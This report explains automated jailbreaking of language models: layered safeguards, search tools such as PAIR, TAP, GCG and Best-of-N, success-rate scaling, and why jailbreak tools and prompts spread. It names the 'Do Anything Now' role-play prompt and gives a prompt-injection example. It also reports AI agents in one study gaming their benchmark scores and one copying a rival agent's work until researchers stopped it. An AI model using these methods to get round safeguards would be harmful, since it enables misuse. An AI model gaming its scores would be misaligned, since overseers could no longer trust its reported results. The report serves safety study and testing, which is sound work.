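# Automated Jailbreaking of Frontier Language Models: Why the Tools Spread and What That Implies for Safeguards

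## What is a jailbreak, and what safeguards must it get past?

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes in text and generates text in reply. The safeguards are usually meant to stop it from helping with something harmful, such as writing malicious software. Some writers prefer the word "bypass", and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, treats the two words as synonyms.

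Safeguards are all the measures a developer takes against misuse of a deployed model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening inputs and outputs with separate programs, monitoring use, taking action against accounts, and limiting access. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* uses the word only for technical measures, but the wider sense is more useful because closing an account can stop misuse as well as a filter can.

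A jailbreak tool, also called a harness, is software that automatically generates, sends and scores many candidate jailbreaks. The model it attacks is called the target model. Criminals can use these tools, but so can a developer's own staff and outside testers for red-teaming, which is authorised attack on a system to find its weaknesses before others do.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, they train it on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a base model with a broad store of information, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Pretraining does not teach the model to refuse requests. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, says that a base model has wide capabilities but no built-in safety rules, and that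 it may produce harmful text or fail to follow instructions.

Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour. Developers train the model to imitate examples of good answers, including refusals. They also have people, or increasingly another AI system guided by written principles, compare pairs of answers. They turn these preferences into a reward signal and train the model to produce answers that score well. Many developers add adversarial training, in which they attack the model themselves and train it to resist those attacks. Refusal training is the general name for all training that makes the model itself decline harmful requests or answer them only safely.

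The second half of that definition is fairly new. Earlier models learned a two-way choice between complying and refusing. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the method that OpenAI adopted for its GPT-5 model, which allows three responses: a full answer, a partial answer that stays general and leaves out operational detail, or a refusal that explains itself and points to something safer. During training, a grader gives each answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

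*r* = *h* · *s*

An answer that seriously breaks the rules has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however useful it is. A curt refusal might have *s* = 1 but *h* = 0.2, and get a reward of 0.2. A refusal that offers a real alternative might get 0.7. Training on this reward pushes the model towards the most helpful answer that the rules permit. Along with the method, OpenAI changed its rules on illicit activity, which now depend on whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, rather than on whether the request looked like a request for harmful instructions.

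Refusal training leaves most of a model's underlying knowledge intact. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that current methods modify surface behaviour without altering capabilities, and points to research in which further training on a few dozen harmful examples undid the refusals. The model must already have had the knowledge, because a few dozen examples could hardly teach it a new field.

Developers could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its pretraining data. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds this promising for complex harms such as weapons development, though nobody can be sure of catching every harmful document in such large collections. Another obstacle is that much of the knowledge is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Material on pathogens helps a model assist with vaccines, but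 it could also help someone modify a pathogen. "Unlearning", which tries to remove knowledge after training, has proved easy to reverse, in some studies with fewer than 100 examples. So most developers leave much of the knowledge in the model and restrict access to it.

### One request through a deployed system

The public rarely uses a bare model. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The same model can therefore have quite different safeguards in different systems. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names: Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards for a small number of trusted partners working on cyber defence.

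Suppose someone asks a commercial chatbot to write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Before any text reaches the model, the provider can verify the user's identity, cap the number of queries, or reserve certain versions of the model for approved users. A vetted medical researcher, for instance, might get a version with fewer restrictions on discussing pathogens. The person asking for ransomware has an ordinary account and gets the ordinary version.

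An input classifier then screens the request. A safety classifier is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the main model, that screens inputs, outputs or internal activity and blocks what it flags. Some developers instruct a general language model to do the screening, while others train a dedicated one, which takes longer to build but costs less to run on heavy traffic. Either can produce a score, and the provider chooses the score at which blocking begins. Anthropic deliberately sets that threshold low enough to catch many requests that are probably innocent, and calls this extra range of blocked requests a "safety margin". Ransomware is well beyond this margin, in a category that Anthropic intends Fable 5's classifiers to block entirely. A request to identify publicly reachable computers might fall inside the margin, in which case the classifier would block it even if it came from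 an honest security worker.

If the wording hides the request's purpose well enough to get through, the request reaches the model, which has been trained to refuse harmful requests. Other monitors may run while the model computes its answer. A probe, which is a very simple classifier, looks for suspicious patterns in the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates. Another program may check the chain of thought, the working notes that many recent models write before answering.

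An output classifier then examines the model's reply. In some systems it does this while the model is still writing, and can cut the reply off partway. It can catch harmful answers to questions that looked harmless.

The earlier layers act within seconds, while the last layer reviews stored records afterwards. A user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or spread the pieces over several accounts, and a classifier that sees one piece at a time may miss the whole. Reviewers with logs have a better chance of seeing it. They can then close accounts, improve the classifiers or, in severe cases, go to the police. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks, and concedes that the policy has real drawbacks. Log review comes too late to stop the first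 harmful answer, but it can shorten the time a jailbreak stays useful.

Of these layers, only refusal training is part of the model itself, because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. The account checks, classifiers and logs operate outside the model. Probes are slightly harder to place, since they read the model's internals but are separate programs that the provider can retrain or switch off. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) makes the same distinction between defences built in through training and defences that operate from outside without changing the parameters. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a finer division of six stages, including one that rewrites the user's prompt to neutralise harmful intent before it reaches the model.

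The division between refusal training and the surrounding layers matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Of these safeguards, only refusal training comes with the download, and someone who intends to misuse the model has no reason to add the others.

Developers stack the layers because each one fails sometimes, a strategy they call defence in depth. If three layers each missed one harmful request in ten, and their misses were independent, one in a thousand would get past all three. But that independence is doubtful. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns that a classifier may fail on the same requests as the model it monitors.

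### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour, while a universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as cyberattack or biological weapons. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the AI Security Institute, likens a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, and links it to harmful projects that take many exchanges with the model. Someone planning to break into a company's network, for example, needs help at every step, so a trick that works only once is of little use.

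*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak technique universal if its attack success rate exceeds 75% in at least one domain. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which the attack gets a response that the judge, a model or rule, counts as harmful. A technique that worked on 80 of 100 cyberattack requests would therefore qualify even if it failed on every question about biology. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of the same project by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares a universal jailbreak to a reusable key.

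Anthropic gives no percentage. It also adds a grade below the narrow harmful jailbreak, for techniques that reach only the safety margin and so unlock things that were probably harmless. A company under public pressure has an obvious interest in classifying bypasses this way. But government and nonprofit testers also distinguish one-off techniques from reusable ones, so that basic distinction doesn't depend on Anthropic's account.

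Breadth is also separate from uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do with other available tools. A universal jailbreak of a weak model may give an attacker nothing new. Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been very serious. The same jailbreak would add nothing today because every ordinary scanner detects the flaw.

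### What the attacker can see

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's replies, like any customer. In a white-box attack, the attacker also has access to the model's internals, including its parameters, and can calculate how a change to the input would change the output. NIST calls the cases in between gray-box.

Open-weight models give everyone white-box access. Some attacks are transferable, meaning they work on models other than the one they were developed on. An attacker can therefore use a downloaded model to find attacks, then try them on a closed commercial service that reveals only its answers.

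An attacker who has a model's parameters may not need a jailbreak. A little further training can remove the model's refusals, after which it will answer plainly worded harmful requests. NIST lists this separately, as an attack on the model itself.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak comes from the user. In prompt injection, as most security specialists use the term, a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else, such as a web page, document or email. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarise the morning's messages, one of which tells the assistant to forward private mail to a stranger. Because the user is the victim, it would make no sense to close their account, as a provider might reasonably do in response to persistent jailbreaking.

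Such attacks work because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and cannot reliably tell them apart. NIST compares this weakness to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor types into a website runs as a database command.

Sources use "prompt injection" differently, which makes some statistics hard to interpret. NIST calls the third-party attack *indirect* prompt injection and also defines a direct kind, in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer. It notes that planted text can use jailbreak techniques too. Bengio and colleagues use the term for any input designed to circumvent safeguards, and cite a crowd-sourced study that found over 60,000 successful attacks. That figure may not be a count of jailbreaks in the strict sense.

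### From hand-written prompts to automated search

People wrote the familiar jailbreaks of 2022 and 2023 by hand, typically asking the model to play a character exempt from the usual rules. NIST gives "Do Anything Now", or DAN, as an example and says such prompts exploit the model's adaptability to different roles. They took patience to write and tended not to last, since providers patch exact prompts that circulate widely, as Timm and colleagues observe, but the same idea often still worked when reworded.

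From 2023, researchers increasingly automated the search for jailbreaks. Some programs alter an input in small steps and keep the changes that bring the target closer to complying. Others use one language model to write attacks on another while a judge grades the replies. NIST points out that this method works with black-box access and needs no person to refine the attempts. Researchers also automated attacks that people had devised. Crescendo, which starts with an innocuous conversation and escalates over several turns, was first carried out by hand, and researchers later used another language model to write the prompts. An automated attack can also be adaptive, meaning that it adjusts its attempts to the particular defence it faces, whereas a prompt copied from a forum is fixed.

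## How does an automated jailbreak tool work?

Most automated jailbreak tools run the same loop. The tool takes a harmful request from a test set, and a generator turns it into a candidate jailbreak. The target model replies, a judge scores the reply, and a selection rule determines what to try next. The tool stops when the judge scores a reply as a success or the budget runs out, then moves on to the next request.

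### The parts of the loop

The test requests set the goal of the search, and some widely used collections of them are poor. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, rejected two collections because they contained duplicates, statements that asked for nothing, and requests that made no sense for a text model, such as making a video. Requests also differ in difficulty. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ranked 159 requests by how many attempts each one took, and the rankings were similar for most pairs of models, with correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8. A tool can therefore look strong because its test requests are easy.

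The generator produces varied attempts. It may be a simple program that makes random changes, or a language model that writes each attempt, though a language model's own safety training can interfere. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, tested three language models as attackers against Vicuna, a small open-weight model. GPT-3.5, the largest attacker, had the lowest success rate, at 69%, while the best reached 88%. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training held it back and that it had more trouble keeping to the required format.

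Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. When Hughes and colleagues sent text prompts that had already worked again, they got a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. If a tool records a single success, it may have been lucky, and the prompt may not work reliably.

The judge's errors do more damage in a loop than in a one-off test because they steer the search. If the judge misses a success, the tool may discard a working candidate. If it counts a failure as a success (a false positive), the tool stops with a worthless reply. Hughes and colleagues checked flagged replies by hand and found that false positives had ended some searches early, which made two models' vulnerability appear to have reached a limit when it had not. Early judges could be very crude. The one in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial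 Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted any reply without certain stock refusal phrases as a success, so an irrelevant answer could pass. Later tools mostly use a language model as the judge.

The selection rule determines how the tool uses its remaining attempts. With a weak rule, the tool either keeps refining a hopeless candidate or discards a promising one.

### What different searches need to know

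Recombining known techniques needs the least information. The tool combines published techniques from a library and doesn't use the target's replies to shape the next candidate. Timm and colleagues call such methods static. Their library has 67 components, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums, and these form more than 100 million valid combinations. That is too many to run, and combinations that experts chose produced many more universal jailbreaks than random ones. The weakness of this approach is that a developer can run much the same library before release and patch whatever works.

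A tool can get more information from refusals by having a language model read them. Chao and colleagues built Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR) this way. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a judge scores the answer. The attacker then receives the prompt, answer and score, explains what to improve, and writes a new version. Each prompt starts a new conversation, so the target has no memory of earlier attempts. PAIR needs only black-box access, and its prompts are in ordinary, readable language.

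In a test of 100 requests, PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88%, Gemini Pro on 73%, GPT-4 on 48%, Llama 2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none. A success against Vicuna took about half a minute and cost about three cents. Most successes came on the first or second attempt of a run, and very long runs did worse because the attacker began to repeat itself. Chao and colleagues therefore preferred many short runs to a few long ones. This suggests that PAIR's early success came more from fresh starts than from learning from refusals.

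*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) changed the selection rule. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker writes several variants of each surviving candidate. An evaluator model removes variants that have drifted from the original request, the target answers the rest, and only the highest-scoring candidates advance to the next round. PAIR amounts to a single branch of this tree with no pruning.

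Mehrotra and colleagues also measured what each change contributed. Against GPT-4 Turbo, the full method succeeded on 84% of requests and used 22.5 queries on average. Without branching, success fell to 48%. Without the check for drift, success fell to 72% and the average rose to 55.4 queries, because drifted candidates wasted queries and could fill all the places in the next round, pushing out the useful ones. Researchers still use the design. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) takes it as background and describes it as a beam search, which keeps only a fixed number of the best candidates at each step.

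Mehrotra and colleagues ran both methods on the same 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the success rate for each target, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Target | PAIR | TAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 94% (14.7) | 98% (11.8) |
| GPT-4 | 60% (39.6) | 90% (28.8) |
| GPT-4o | 78% (40.3) | 94% (16.2) |
| Gemini Pro | 81% (11.3) | 96% (12.4) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% (55.0) | 60% (116.2) |
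| Llama 2 7B | 0% (60.0) | 4% (66.4) |

These rates are out of date, since developers have replaced all these models. Davies describes attackers and defenders as improving in response to each other. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues searched for universal jailbreaks and still found dozens for Grok 4.5, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

Gradient-guided search needs far more information, because it uses the model's parameters. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It leaves the harmful request as it is and adds a short string of text, which it then adjusts to make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The tool minimises a loss, a number that measures how far it is from this goal:

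loss = −log *p*(agreeing opening | request and added text)

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to that opening. The idea is that a model that begins by agreeing will usually go on to answer.

A gradient shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the input. But text consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and no token can change by a tiny amount, so the gradient is only a rough guide. GCG uses it to make a shortlist of replacement tokens, calculates the exact loss for a sample of them, keeps the best and repeats the process hundreds of times. An agreeing opening is also an imperfect measure of success, since a model can agree and then write something harmless.

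Zou and colleagues could not compute the gradients of closed models, so they searched for text that worked on many requests and several open-weight models at once, then sent it to commercial services. At least one of several such texts worked for 86.6% of requests on GPT-3.5, 66% on PaLM 2, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suggest that the GPT models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, had learned from ChatGPT's outputs. When the search ran too long, the text worked less well on closed models because it had become too closely fitted to the open ones.

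This kind of transfer soon weakened. Mehrotra and colleagues took 50 GCG attacks that had worked on Vicuna and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, but none worked. They think that providers may have updated their models against GCG, and that text without natural meaning may transfer less well anyway. Such text is also easy to detect. In Chao and colleagues' tests, a filter for improbable text cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 3%, but cut PAIR's only from 88% to 81%.

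GCG's results also show that a success rate means little without its test set and judge. Zou and colleagues reported 56% on Llama 2 when attacking one request at a time. Chao and colleagues measured 2% with different requests and a different judge.

Best-of-N, the method of Hughes and colleagues, makes small random changes to the form of a request, keeping it intelligible, and tries again until something works or the budget runs out. It does not use failed attempts to guide later ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when asked once in plain words, 41% with up to 100 variations per request, and 78% with up to 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% at 10,000. A run of 100 variations on GPT-4o cost about $9 and drew harmful answers to half the requests. The same approach worked on images and speech.

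After 500 attempts on text, Best-of-N's random changes produced success rates on three leading models that were 3.5 to 22 times those from repeating the request unchanged. But Hughes and colleagues found no meaningful link between the changes that worked and the content of the request, and successful prompts did not work reliably when repeated. This suggests that Best-of-N exploits randomness rather than a particular weakness. An attacker can reuse the procedure but has to run a new search for each request.

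Multi-turn attacks, such as Crescendo, which escalates gradually, use the target's memory of the conversation, and the attacker can adjust each message to the last reply. They need only an ordinary chat window. But an attacker model has to stick to its plan over many turns, and some do this badly.

An attacker model can also be trained by reinforcement learning. It gets a reward for each successful jailbreak, and the training changes its parameters so that similar attempts become more likely. This takes many scored attempts, but the trained attacker can apply what it has learned to new requests, whereas PAIR's attacker starts from nothing each time. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes "investigator agents" of this kind. Some had only a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and still jailbroke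 much larger models.

Attackers can also combine techniques from different families. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another published technique and needed 274 attempts to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about 6,000 using Best-of-N alone.

### The arithmetic of persistence

Suppose that each attempt at a request succeeds with probability *p*, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all *N* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one success is

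1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000, and 95% after 3,000. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts may therefore do little against someone who can automate thousands of them.

Real attempts rarely fit these assumptions. Tools such as PAIR and TAP are designed so that each attempt depends on earlier ones. A provider may also notice the failures and close the account. Some repetitions only duplicate an earlier attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hundred attempts in one of its own experiments were one attempt copied a hundred times, because neither the prompt nor the target's way of answering varied.

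The formula also gives the wrong answer when *p* is an average over different requests. Suppose half the requests in a test set have a *p* of 1% and the other half a *p* of 0.001%. The average is about 0.5%, which would imply a success rate above 99% after 1,000 attempts. The actual rate would be about 50%, because nearly all of the easy requests would succeed but only about 1% of the hard ones would. A request that has failed 1,000 times is probably one of the hard ones.

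Zhang and colleagues' results show how large this effect can be. They gave an attacker 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful behaviours, against a small open-weight model with each of two defences. The first, in which the model checked the request itself while answering, stopped 99.8% of single attempts. The second, a separate classifier, stopped 95.6%. If every behaviour had been equally hard to elicit, then under the formula about 18 would have got past the first defence and about 99 past the second. The actual numbers were 12 and 10. The classifier failed repeatedly on the same few behaviours, whereas the self-check was part of the same random process as the answer, so every new attempt gave it another chance to fail.

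Hughes and colleagues found that a power law described the average success rate in their experiments fairly well:

−log(*ASR*) = *aN*^(−*b*)

*ASR* is the attack success rate after *N* attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request, so a larger *b* means that the success rate rises faster with more attempts. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000, imply a *b* of about 0.28. Each tenfold increase in attempts then cuts −log(*ASR*) nearly in half, and 100,000 attempts would succeed on about 88% of the requests. The success rate rises more slowly than in the formula for a single request, but an attacker can increase it by making more attempts without devising a new method.

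The fit was good enough for short-range forecasts. From the first 1,000 attempts, Hughes and colleagues predicted the final success rates, mostly after 7,200 or 10,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts tended to underestimate success rates against the most vulnerable models. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that Best-of-N may eventually succeed on any request, but the equation is weak evidence for that, because its predicted success rate approaches 100% whatever its constants. Some requests might have no chance of success, and a finite number of attempts cannot distinguish them from requests with a very small chance.

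In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) trace the power law in the average success rate to the very hard requests. For each individual request, they found that the shortfall from certain success shrank exponentially with more attempts, as the simpler formula predicts. They then proved that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* only if the density of requests with single-attempt success probability *p* is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1) near zero. With a *b* of 0.28, that density rises steeply as *p* approaches zero, so many requests have a tiny chance of success on each attempt. The easy requests succeed early, and the hard ones then slow the rise in the average. Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports this account. Best-of-N broke every request on it within the budget, so it had no such group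 of hard requests, and its success rate rose faster than any power law.

This suggests that it is better to estimate how difficulty varies across requests before forecasting. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) does this by giving each request its own success probability, drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that a beta distribution leads to a power law.

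Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model the chances follow a different distribution, with fewer extremely hard requests, and the exponent grows slowly as attempts accumulate. He fitted the model to runs of up to 100 variations and used it to predict results at 10,000. If he is right, a fixed power law fitted to a short test will underestimate a persistent attacker, which would be consistent with the errors Hughes and colleagues saw on their most vulnerable models. But Biroli tested only open-weight models of 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of his experiments also added noise inside the language model instead of changing the text, so it is unclear whether the exponent grows the same way in large commercial systems.

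### When capable models run the loop

Early tools relied on detailed instructions for the attacker model and a fixed search procedure. Hagendorff and colleagues tested whether reasoning models, which work through a problem in hidden notes before answering, could manage without most of this. They gave four of them, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B, one set of written instructions and let each hold ten-turn conversations with nine target models without human intervention. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the replies from 0 to 5, and only a 5, meaning detailed help that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

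The study's best-known figure, which other papers often repeat without explanation, is a success rate of 97.14%. This means that 68 of the 70 requests got the top score in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. The figure applies to someone who can use all four attackers and try all nine target models, so it is a poor guide to any one model. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring answer to 90% of the requests for at least one attacker, GPT-4o to 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet to only 2.86%, or two requests. The conversations clearly made a difference, because when Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests to the targets directly, even the most compliant target gave a top-scoring answer to only about 4%.

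The attackers differed almost as much as the targets. DeepSeek-R1 got a top score against at least one target on 90% of the requests, while Qwen3 did so on only 13%. Qwen3 often told the target its strategy, and sometimes switched from attempting the jailbreak to trying to prevent it. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once it had succeeded. The attackers mostly used the persuasion strategies listed in their instructions and added little of their own.

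Hagendorff and colleagues warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of stronger models can wear down the safeguards of earlier ones. Their results show that an ordinary reasoning model could run this kind of attack with almost no expert help. The results are weaker evidence of a trend, because the four attacking models came from different developers and don't form a scale of capability, and because Qwen3 failed largely through confusion about its task.

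*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to write and improve the search algorithms that find jailbreaks, rather than to write jailbreaks directly. A coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, received 33 existing GCG-style methods, their past results and a scoring program. It proposed a new algorithm, wrote the code, ran it within a fixed computing budget, studied the result and repeated the process. The researchers then tested the algorithms on targets the agent had not seen.

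In one experiment the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that developers can use as a filter. On 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best algorithm got 80% past the filter, compared with 47.5% for the best earlier method. A second, independent run reached a similar 75%. Even when a request passes the filter, the model behind it may still refuse.

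In another experiment, the agents developed algorithms for making small models produce random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger, unrelated model that its developers had trained to resist such attacks. The best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the strongest earlier method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. Success only required forcing a fixed word into the reply, so the test did not measure whether the algorithms could elicit harmful content. It does show that the agents had found better general search methods, rather than just learning the quirks of one model.

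Very little in those methods was new. The agents mostly combined parts of published algorithms and adjusted their numerical settings, and their few original ideas were mainly ways to escape when the search got stuck. The results also depended heavily on the library of earlier work. Claude Opus 4.6 brought the loss down to 0.12 when it started with all 33 earlier methods, but only to 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it had internet access and found another published method there. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.06 and 6.03. *Claudini* attributes the lack of novelty partly to the experimental set-up, which made the agents run a complete attack to test each idea, and treats the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

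The agents also gamed their scores. In one run, Claude ran out of real improvements, then exceeded the permitted length of the attack text and searched for lucky random starting points. This raised its score on the practice target but did not help on new ones. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that satisfied the benchmark without improving the search. In a separate run, an agent noticed a rival agent on the same computers and copied its solutions until the researchers stopped it. An automated researcher therefore shares a weakness with simple jailbreak tools, because both pursue whatever their scoring rule rewards.

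*Claudini* describes the potential for serious misuse as limited, because the algorithms need white-box access. The algorithms carried over from small models to a larger one, but the tool still had to compute each attack using the target model's parameters.

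## Why do jailbreak tools spread freely, and could the spread be stopped?

Anyone can download software for automated jailbreaking, and much of it comes from companies and universities that want to make models safer. Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's garak send hostile inputs to a model and score the replies. Promptfoo does similar work for businesses that build applications on somebody else's model. HarmBench, which university researchers built with the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, provides a standard set of harmful requests and code for a range of published attacks, so researchers can compare attacks and defences on equal terms.

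These groups release their software because safeguards need testing in bulk. A developer testing a new classifier has to run the same automated loop as an attacker, and the software can't check whether the person running it is a tester with permission or an attacker without it.

Defenders sometimes need jailbroken models too. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to draft many of the harmful requests for their tests. They also had it answer the requests, and built their scoring guides from the answers. They used other open-weight models to rate the drafts because commercial models often refused. Much of this material would be useful to an attacker.

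### Why people publish

Researchers expect a published result to come with enough detail for others to repeat and check it. When Chao and colleagues tested GCG on Llama 2, they got a far lower success rate than Zou and colleagues had reported. They could not have found that gap if Zou and colleagues had kept GCG private.

Some researchers now publish less detail about jailbreaks. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested twelve known techniques on eight open-weight models for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They published the scores but reserved the prompts, templates, code and detailed settings for authorised auditors and trusted researchers, partly to avoid helping attackers and partly to stop developers from tuning their models to a known set of attacks.

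Withholding the prompts prevents outsiders from testing explanations for why three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than when asked plainly. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may have been robust, may not have understood the altered prompts, or may have refused anything that looked like a jailbreak, whatever it asked for. The judges may also have made mistakes. The techniques remained in circulation even though the prompts were withheld, because Maple and colleagues had drawn them from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions.

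A technique is also just text, or an idea that fits into a few lines. Anyone can copy it for free, and nobody can recall the copies. The software is becoming less important too. Hagendorff and colleagues turned ordinary reasoning models into attackers with one set of written instructions, so a person with a capable model and a good description may not need a dedicated tool.

Some people publish jailbreaks because they object to the safeguards. The best known calls himself Pliny the Liberator, or Pliny the Prompter. He told VentureBeat in 2024 that he disliked being told what he couldn't do, and that he wanted people to see what the models could really do and how little the guardrails achieved. Failure First, a small blog on AI safety, counted 149 jailbreak prompts aimed at 40 platforms in his prompt library, L1B3RT45. The library is part of a larger framework, G0DM0D3, under the MIT licence,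 which lets anyone copy, alter or sell the material. Failure First extracted every prompt and used them in its own tests.

Pliny has not always reported his findings privately, even when money was on offer. In August 2025 OpenAI released its open-weight GPT-OSS models and launched a $500,000 challenge for people who found new risks in them. According to Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025), Pliny disclosed his findings publicly instead of submitting them to OpenAI. He declared the models "liberated" in a post on X.

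In July 2026, however, he announced that he would withhold a technique he claimed was universal. The announcement is weak evidence that the technique works, since outsiders can't test it. It does show that even a committed publisher may hold something back, though only by his own choice.

Others publish for reputation or business. 0DIN, a company that runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, published *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* after a jailbreak by Pliny drew wide attention to Claude Fable 5. The post promotes the company's collection of other working jailbreaks and its scanning tool. Independent researchers also need public work to show employers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, an essay in the magazine AI Frontiers, that many jailbreakers post their findings on X because the official programmes would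 require them to stay silent indefinitely.

### What a patch removes

A developer can block a published jailbreak with a filter that matches its exact wording, but this stops only people who paste the prompt unchanged. Training the model or a classifier on many variations of it may stop a whole family of prompts.

Providers patch widely circulated prompts, so Timm and colleagues wrote and tested new, more general versions based on the ideas behind public prompts. They describe papers and forums as sources of techniques rather than ready-made attacks. Combinations of the rewritten techniques still produced universal jailbreaks in some leading models, so patching the published wording had not been enough.

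Software has the same problem. PentesterLab's *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026) describes the work of Luke Jahnke, who in 2018 published the first universal exploit for the Ruby programming language that chains together gadgets, harmless fragments of existing code, to run an attacker's commands. After one such chain became public, Ruby's maintainers patched only enough gadgets to break it, and Jahnke built a new chain from those that remained. PentesterLab, a training company for security testers, concludes that patches should do more than break the published exploit.

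Developers disagree about how hard a deeper fix is for a language model. Google has argued that jailbreaks don't suit an ordinary disclosure programme because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. Both could be right, since a classifier may quickly learn to catch a class of attack while the model it protects remains just as vulnerable.

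A broad patch can also block innocent requests. Maple and colleagues warn that a developer can train a system to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the request inside is benign. The system then scores better under attack, but it has learned to reject a format and may be no better at recognising harm.

Even so, many known jailbreaks stop working on newer models. When 0DIN tested known jailbreaks on successive Claude models, 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5. More may work on Fable 5, because Anthropic suspended access before 0DIN finished testing. 0DIN has a commercial interest in the jailbreaks that remain, but its own figures show a fall of more than 90%. The 11 jailbreaks may not be universal, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Timm and colleagues' failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

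None of this helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. The developer can improve the next version but can't change the existing copies, so a published jailbreak will keep working on them.

### Hosting rules, terms of service and the law

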